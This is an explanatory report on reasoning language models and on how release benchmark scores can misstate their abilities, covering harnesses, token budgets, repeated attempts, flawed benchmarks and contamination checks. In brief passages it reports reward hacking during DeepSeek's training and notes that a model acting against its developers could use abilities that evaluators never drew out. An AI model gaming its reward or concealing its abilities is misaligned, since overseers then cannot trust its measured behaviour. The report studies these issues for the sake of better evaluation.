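# What reasoning language models can do beyond their release benchmarks, and how outsiders find out

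## Reasoning models and what a release benchmark measures

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Its developer trains it to do this mostly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. When a company releases such a model, it publishes scores on standard tests, called release benchmarks. At launch, these scores are often most of the evidence outsiders have about what the model can do. The model may be more or less capable than its scores suggest, or have abilities that no test covers.

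Earlier chatbots began answering at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, shows how they differ from reasoning systems with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted each clue to fit that answer. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before settling on a coffee bean.

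### Training on answers a program can check

From 2022, researchers got language models to write out their reasoning steps through prompting alone, using a few worked examples or a request as short as "Let's think step by step". Around 2024, developers began training models to do this. OpenAI kept most of its method private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method, which is simple at its core, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

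DeepSeek's engineers started with a base model and sampled 16 answers to each question. A program scored the answers, comparing mathematical results with the known ones and running code against prepared test cases. An answer also earned a reward for putting its working between the required markers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step then makes text like the right answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

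No one showed this first version, R1-Zero, how to reason. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew steadily longer. Both accuracy and answer length jumped when the engineers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

The method needs verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and without judgement. It suits writing poorly because no simple rule can mark an essay. When DeepSeek's engineers used another model as the marker, long training led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earned higher marks without doing the task better. Software engineering tasks took so long to check that the company did little of this training on them, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports no great improvement on such work. Many release benchmarks also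 use tasks that a program can mark, because such tests are easy to run, so their scores tend to show how well these models do the kinds of task they were trained on most.

### Paying for performance at the time of use

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. OpenAI made the case for it on 12 September 2024, when it released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that accuracy on the AIME rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The charts of both trends used a logarithmic scale for compute, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. According to *o1 a technical primer*, developers already knew how to turn training compute into better predictions, and could now turn test-time compute into better decisions.

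Extra computation can also be used to generate many answers to each problem and choose among them. The full o1 model averaged 74% on the AIME with a single answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separate scoring model picked from 1,000. Taking the most common answer, or majority voting, predates o1. According to slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), it raised the score of an earlier Google model, Minerva, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics benchmark, with the gain levelling off before 100 samples.

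OpenAI's announcement led with o1's scores, but the model available that day was o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on the AIME with one answer per problem. OpenAI also withheld the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. The full o1 followed in December 2024 and DeepSeek's model in January 2025. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers of all major general-purpose models used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Since then, "reasoning model" has described nearly every leading language model.

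### One row of a release table

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra*, which includes a long table of scores. One row covers ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The other cells in the row are blank.

Most of the gap between Astra and a perfect score depends on the scaffold, or harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's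 *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With that same harness, Astra's 62.7% is still a very large jump over Sol's score.

The September table compares Astra using retained reasoning and condensed conversations with Sol using neither. OpenAI reasonably defends these settings in a footnote, saying that they match real use better and do not target this benchmark. But the table leaves out how much Sol gained from the same settings, which OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

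The row also doesn't name the task set, which was the foundation's "Semi-Private" one. It gives no cost and no token budget (the cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt), only a general note that scores are "the maximum at any effort". ARC Prize reports costs of about $26,000 for the lower score and $19,000 for the higher. The row also omits the number of attempts and the scoring rule. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and warns that ordinary ChatGPT may behave slightly differently.

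Other rows of the same table show why such details matter.

| Missing detail | Score in the table | What OpenAI's notes add |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Astra, 39.0% on ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | The set has 20 browser vulnerabilities, and some may be impossible to exploit, so the ceiling is unknown |
| Limits | GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.5% on the same test | A 300-turn limit held Sol back; it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |
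| Attempts | Astra, 88.0% on SRE-Bench | This is the result of one attempt; within four attempts Astra solved 99.2% |
| Grader | Claude Opus 5, 56.4% on HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, marked the answers |
| Exact model | Claude Fable 5.1, 30.4% on ExploitGym | The score belongs to Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards |

Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench's reverse-engineering tasks in one attempt (pass@1) and 68.7% within four (pass@4). If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. It solved some tasks on a retry but kept failing many others. A single percentage doesn't show that difference, which matters when deciding whether to let the model try again.

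Token budgets vary just as widely between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual published allowance at 16,000 tokens for HealthBench, 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam and a million for FrontierMath. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) asks testers to state the date of a run as well, because companies switch an existing model name to a new model without announcing it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that so many variables make any two scores hard to compare.

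Most of the detail above comes from OpenAI's own footnotes, but reports of the scores tend to omit them. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks from the release materials of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies had few of them in common, and each tended to drop a test once its models did well on it. On 27 of the 52, at least one company's models had already scored above 80%. Some of this is sensible, since a test that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them, but it also makes it hard to follow one ability across companies or over several years.

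### What can lie beyond a score

A model may be able to do more with a larger budget. OpenAI entered a version of o1, with extra training in programming, under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000. The contest score accurately measured performance under the contest's rules but understated what a patient user with a large budget could get. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that tests with fixed budgets may understate what newer models can do by a growing margin.

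Benchmarks also miss a lot of interesting behaviour, because their designers have to write the tasks and decide what counts as success in advance. OpenAI reports that while it was running the ExploitBench tasks from June to August 2026, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn specified flaws into working attacks, so Astra's score of 39.0% does not reflect this discovery, which is arguably the more important result.

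A model may also do less than its score suggests, especially on work that is messy or hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap", meaning that systems do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. It describes their abilities as "jagged" because they solve hard problems but fail at basic ones. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues put success rates on realistic workplace tests, such as simulated customer service, below 40%. That figure is a year old, and newer models may well beat it, but the underlying reason remains, which is that reinforcement learning works best where a checker exists. An early sign of this came from OpenAI's own trials, in which human judges preferred o1-preview to the older GPT-4o by a wide margin on mathematics and coding, but not on some ordinary language tasks.

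McFadyen and colleagues warn that tests understate a model's ability, while the *International AI Safety Report* warns that they overstate its usefulness. Both can be right about the same model, because a test can give it too small a budget and also use tasks that are neater than the job they are supposed to represent. These errors do not cancel, since a bigger budget doesn't make the tasks more like the job.

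### Why failure and success count differently

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure shows only that one set-up did not produce a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on ability but never an upper one. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on a security benchmark. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

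Many failures have little to do with a model's ability. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) opens with the simplest case, in which a limit on output length cuts the model off before it reaches its answer. Anthropic found that a brief spike in memory use can shut down the test environment during a task that would otherwise have succeeded. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government AI safety institutes, tested an early version of o1 before its release, it repeatedly made mistakes when calling tools. The testers had to rework their prompts and scaffold before the scores were informative.

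That sort of repair is part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, scaffolds or extra training to get a model's best performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that there is no clear point at which elicitation is sufficient, since some further improvement is always possible. The two institutes acknowledged that they had spent far less per task than a human expert would have cost, and that they expected users to discover techniques they had missed.

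Passing a test is evidence of ability only if the model didn't pass by luck, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, or because the questions were in its training data (contamination). OpenAI built the newer ExploitBench set because it worried that models had already seen the older vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100% on the old set and 39.0% on the new one. Contamination could explain part of that drop, but so could harder or impossible tasks, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. Even real success on a test task doesn't guarantee success on a different task.

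A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is stronger after weeks of skilled elicitation than after a quick trial. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out a danger if they were better than any likely attacker at drawing out what the model can do, though they doubt that current testers are. They do not say the same of a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

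### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models first, with full access and a stake in the results. Government institutes, such as those in the US and UK, concentrate on dangerous abilities and sometimes test models before release. Among non-profits, ARC Prize maintains its own benchmark, while Epoch AI runs tests under documented settings and gathers results from elsewhere. Academics build many of the benchmarks and audit how others use them, usually with no more access than a paying customer. Commercial testers include companies that publish rankings and firms that try a model on their own work. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI quotes several of these firms, all of which were pleased with the model. The page also includes a composite index from Artificial Analysis, one of the ranking companies, on which Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

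## Independent checks of published scores

In December 2024, OpenAI announced record scores for o3, a reasoning model it released the following April. Two outside organisations tested the released version, and both measured much lower scores. Later checks found errors in the benchmarks themselves, some large enough to change what the scores mean.

### o3 before and after release

One of the two benchmarks was FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each. In the December livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the models then available solved less than 2% of them and that o3 could solve over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". According to the news site BusinessGhana, Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

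The other benchmark was ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize ran the test for the announcement, using 100 puzzles that it keeps private. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times the computation. The released o3 did worse at every setting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, and a few months later its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported 60.8% at high.

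Extra effort at test time is the most likely main cause of the FrontierMath gap, because OpenAI itself had reported both low and high scores. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. Epoch's result for o3 agrees with OpenAI's lower figure, and its o3-mini result of 11% is also close to the lower one. Glazer did not know how OpenAI had reached the higher scores, but he suggested some mix of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting.

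The two organisations also tested o3 on different problem sets, OpenAI on 180 problems and Epoch on 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. This difference probably explains little of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If Epoch's set included the earlier problems, except for ten that Epoch had made public, o3 would have scored between 12% and 16% by solving the same ones again, even if it had failed every newer problem.

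On ARC-AGI-1 the causes are harder to separate. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, with less test-time compute and extra tuning for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but did not train the released model on them directly. Candid.Technology quoted Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying the company had made the model more cost-efficient and more useful in general. Even with only 6 samples, the preview scored 15 points higher than the released model did at high effort, and any of these changes could account for the gap. When ARC Prize published the December scores, it had not tested a version without the puzzle training.

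The released model was also far cheaper to run. In mid-2025 ARC Prize put the preview's cost at $200 a puzzle, against $0.50 for the released o3 at high effort. It has since repriced the preview's tokens, which lowers the preview's cost to about $27 a puzzle, still more than 50 times that of the released model. ARC Prize called accuracy scores without costs "marketing, not science" and argued that every score should be reported with its cost.

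OpenAI's ARC-AGI-1 scores were real, since ARC Prize measured them. Epoch did not take part in the runs behind the 25% on FrontierMath, though its results don't contradict that figure. But both headline scores came from a system that customers couldn't buy, and Glazer was fairly sure that no public setting would reproduce the higher mathematics scores.

### When the re-run goes wrong

An outsider's lower score isn't always more accurate. When ARC Prize first ran o3 at high effort, it got answers for only 37 of the 100 private puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. Counting the 63 unanswered puzzles as failures would give a score of about 30%. The later score of 60.8% suggests that both figures were far from accurate. Faster answers were more often correct, so the 37 puzzles were probably easier than the rest, and ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

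Epoch AI also had technical trouble in July 2025, when it tested Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on the 48 private problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section. Eight problems had network errors or time-outs, and Epoch generally counted these as wrong. In one run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easier tiers, Epoch counted 21 of 290 problems as wrong after at least ten failed retries each.

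By January 2026, time-outs were delaying Epoch AI's test of GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4, so Epoch's staff ran the problems manually on the ChatGPT website. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 15 of the 48 problems (31%), up from the previous record of 19%. Counting the time-outs as failures could have hidden the new record.

### Errors in the benchmarks

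Rerunning a test repeats any mistakes in its questions or marking. To find those mistakes, someone has to check the tasks one by one. In 2026 OpenAI did this for two coding benchmarks and Epoch did it for FrontierMath.

OpenAI built the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older set and keeping 500. Each task gives the model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the fix. The model writes a change without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

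OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark), mostly tests that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass any of the flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest reachable score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that limit may be part of the reason.

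OpenAI's audit looked at failures, so it would have missed tasks whose tests are loose enough for a wrong fix to pass. The share of flawed tasks in the full 500 is therefore unknown and could be higher than 16%.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI sells coding models and so has a stake in how people measure them, but Artificial Analysis had already lost confidence in SWE-bench Pro and removed it from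 its coding index in mid-June, The Decoder reports.

FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the share rose to 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

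These audits and Epoch's earlier corrections include errors that push scores in both directions.

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated detail | A task on Python type hints fails any fix without a function named `get_annotation`, a name missing from the task description | Too low |
| Tests cover more than the task | A task describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests check fixes for three | Too low |
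| Tests check too little | Some SWE-bench Pro tests accept incomplete fixes | Too high |
| The marking program is wrong | On one Tier 4 problem, Epoch had to regrade its runs and give credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | Too low |
| The problem statement is wrong | After Epoch corrected another Tier 4 problem, two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it | Usually too low |

On FrontierMath, the errors mostly lowered models' scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that the revision raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. In the o3 dispute, OpenAI and Epoch had both used the uncorrected problems, so their respective scores of 25% and 10% may both have been too low. Wrong answer keys also lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, because a model loses no points on a problem it would have failed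 anyway.

Both reviews of SWE-bench Pro found that roughly a quarter of its tasks had faults that could block a correct solution, not counting tasks whose main fault was loose testing. The best score had already reached 80.3%, above the limit of about 76% that these faults might be expected to impose. Some of the faults probably block only certain correct solutions, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. It can also pass because it has seen the original code.

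### Finding out whether a model has seen the test

OpenAI first suspected contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One task required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced this parameter. If all 31 solutions depended on memorized information like this, it would have added about 6 percentage points to the model's score on the 500-task benchmark. Some of the solutions may instead have been lucky guesses.

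OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the original fix, and over 15 turns it tried different ways to get each model to recall details. A separate model checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording for some tasks. Gemini gave details of one task, including line numbers from the fix, when GPT-5 supplied only the task's identifier.

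This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material during training. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI published no count of the affected tasks. OpenAI also used non-reasoning models for this experiment. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI recommends that benchmark authors password-protect their files and include canary strings, which are markers that let developers filter the files out of training data.

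Keeping a test private protects it more directly, but the protection depends on who holds copies. In January, Fortune (2025) described the controversy over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, whose problems were supposed to be new to every model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

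Withholding some of the problems also gave Epoch a way to look for contamination. By January 2026 OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch had withheld the other 20. Epoch reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. A model that had memorised OpenAI's copies should have done better on the 28. The result doesn't support the suspicion that OpenAI's access had inflated the score, though with so few problems, and no guarantee that the two groups were equally hard, the comparison could miss a small advantage.

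ARC Prize's December test of o3 allows a similar comparison between 400 public puzzles and the 100 private ones. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 82.8% on the public set and 75.7% on the private one. With 1,024 samples, it scored 91.5% and 87.5%. The gaps could be due to exposure to the public puzzles or to a slightly harder private set. Either way, o3 kept most of its performance on the unpublished puzzles.

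Testers can also change the names, numbers or form of a known question so that a memorised answer no longer fits. If the new version is no harder, a large drop in the score suggests that the model relied on the familiar one. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he proposed a harder version, and the model solved that too. This is only one problem, but remembering the original answer would not have been enough to solve the harder version.

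The remaining option is to use questions written after the model finished training. Each year's mathematics competitions supply these, though the questions soon spread online and many resemble older ones. Glazer suggested collecting 30 new research-level problems in a month, testing every model on them at once and then publishing the whole set. Readers could then see exactly what the models had solved, which FrontierMath's secrecy prevents.

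Some weaknesses that testers reported in 2025 have not lasted. In mid-2025 ARC Prize found that no model scored above 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that all the leading systems shared the same limitations. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was scoring far above 8.6% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3. FrontierMath scores rose just as sharply. In June 2026 Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the corrected Tier 4, although some of the rise since the original version came from the corrections.

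Deveci and Ataman cite two well-known papers, *GSM-Symbolic* and *The Illusion of Thinking*, among the evidence that models did poorly when they had to generalise. Both papers gave good reason to doubt the scores published at the time. But the models they tested are now more than a year old, so they provide little evidence about whether current models have the same weakness.

### Which results companies leave out

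Checking the scores a company has published doesn't reveal the scores it has left out. The choice of benchmarks can make a model look better than it is, even if every published score is correct. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

Deveci and Ataman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had adopted many new tests of mathematics, programming and image-based reasoning since 2023, but no new ones for reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning. That could be because models already did well in those areas, or because coding and tool use sell better. They also found that a model's scores on tests of the same type tended to rise and fall together. A missing coding score may therefore matter little if the company reports another coding test, but a company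 reporting nothing on a whole type of task is more worrying.

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it published the audit behind the decision, so others could judge whether its reasons were sound. Readers can't do that when a developer drops a benchmark from its release table without comment.

Independent leaderboards can fill some of the gaps by testing every company's models on the same tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tests each model with the same simple scaffold, which works only through a command line, instead of the developer's own software. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate what a customer would get with the developer's tools. A common scaffold also doesn't fix the faulty tasks that OpenAI later found.

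### What a matching score leaves open

If an outsider gets the same score under the same conditions, readers can be fairly confident that the developer reported it accurately. But the score still reflects only what the test measures. On FrontierMath, for example, a model submits a short program that returns the answer, so it can get full marks without a proof.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems have examined the reasoning behind models' correct answers. Jay Pantone found that the models' solutions to two of his problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Ken Ono was generally favourable about a solution to his problem but had some reservations about the rigour of its explanation. Rerunning the test would not explain why models kept failing another problem, but Epoch AI reports its author's theory that they make a plausible assumption and never try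 to prove it.

Finding out whether models can write sound proofs requires a different kind of test. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a 2026 test in which experts met at Harvard for two days to grade complete proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were small and easy to repair, the standard many journals use for minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

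## Experiments that vary the effort spent on a model

Re-running a benchmark shows whether a score can be reproduced under the same conditions. Other experiments keep the model the same but vary the effort spent getting answers from it. They help show how much of a low score is due to the model and how much to the tester's budget, software or skill.

The simplest change is to let the model reason for longer. Testers can also let it attempt a task many times and use a checker to pick a good attempt, or tell it that an answer is wrong so that it tries again. Tools and better scaffolds help too. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code during the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the model wrote a program to solve a maze, then others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

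Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model itself by training it on extra examples. This can bring out an existing ability or teach a new one, and a higher score afterwards doesn't show which happened.

### What repeated attempts can do

The usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

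pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of failing 100 times in a row, so its pass@100 is about 87%. It needs 35 attempts for a better than even chance of at least one success and 149 for a 95% chance.

Testers don't know p, so they run N attempts, count the C successes, and calculate the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, would include a success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard formula, 1 minus the number of ways to choose k failures divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives a pass@5 of 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

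Correlated attempts can make the simple formula far too optimistic. Take a benchmark on which a model averages 2% with a single attempt:

- If every task has a 2% success rate, the model solves about 87% of the tasks within 100 attempts.
- If half the tasks have a 4% rate and the other half are impossible for it, the model solves about 49%.
- If it always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it still solves 2%.

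Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives an upper limit when testers apply it to an average success rate. They also measured almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem, so the correlation came from some problems being much harder than others. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on SRE-Bench followed the same pattern. It is safer to estimate pass@k for each task separately and then average the results.

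A high pass@k is useful only if something can recognise the successful attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with and without an automatic way to do this. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% within 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model produced a correct answer to 82.9% within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. But when the researchers chose the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

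More votes can even make the final answer worse. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer may win a vote among three samples by luck but will almost certainly lose a vote among a thousand. Bay and Yearick find that voting settles within a few dozen samples. They argue that for most real work the hard part is recognising a right answer, since few fields have a reliable checker.

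Checkers also make mistakes. Some coding benchmarks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong fix to pass. A rise in pass@k on such a benchmark may come partly from wrong fixes that passed.

### How much extra effort helps on different tasks

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) compared five reasoning models with four conventional ones on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, calendar planning and mazes. In most cases each model answered every question five times. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, a conventional model, up to 256 attempts at finding the shortest route through a set of points, with a perfect checker to pick the best. Its success rate rose from 42% to 95% on the easy routes but did not improve significantly on the hard ones.

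Longer reasoning had similar limits. As the route problems got harder, the models' answers stopped getting longer at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy fell quickly. On calendar planning, answers kept getting longer and accuracy held up better. Long answers sometimes signaled that a model was struggling. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within about 3 points of each other, though R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

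On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4o averaged 48.1%. At least one of its five attempts was right on 74.2% of questions, 3.5 points below the best reasoning model's average. Five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems for Balachandran and colleagues' view that a conventional model with a good checker could nearly match a reasoning model.

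These models are all well over a year old. The most thorough test of newer ones is the 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which covered six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same scaffold on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those runs it learned after each answer whether the answer was right. Runs could last 5 to 30 million tokens, and summaries replaced old text when the history grew too long. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

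| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain from the larger budget | Average gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
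| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The last two columns overlap, so their gains can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect their large starting budgets. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but measures it from 1 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro may also have had little room for improvement, since the six models averaged 67% at the full budget and many of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

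All these scores give credit for a right answer at any point in a run, even if the model later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then submitted a worse one. Someone relying on a model for medical advice would have no examiner to pick out the better earlier answer, so they would get the final one.

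Telling a model that its answer was wrong helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, the feedback made no statistically significant difference. A programmer can realistically get such feedback from failing tests, but someone asking an open question in history or biology is much less likely to have it.

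The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with the budget split, probably because each run's share was too small to finish the task. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. Their progress at large budgets came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens.

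### Success against token budget

Testing a model at one budget gives only one score, but if testers record when each success happens during a long run, they can plot the success rate at every smaller budget too. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is harder to interpret, since the model may have reached its limit or the scaffold may have stopped it from making progress.

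Some of the clearest evidence that models do better with larger token budgets comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts with the larger budget cost about $10 each on average, which ordinary users can afford.

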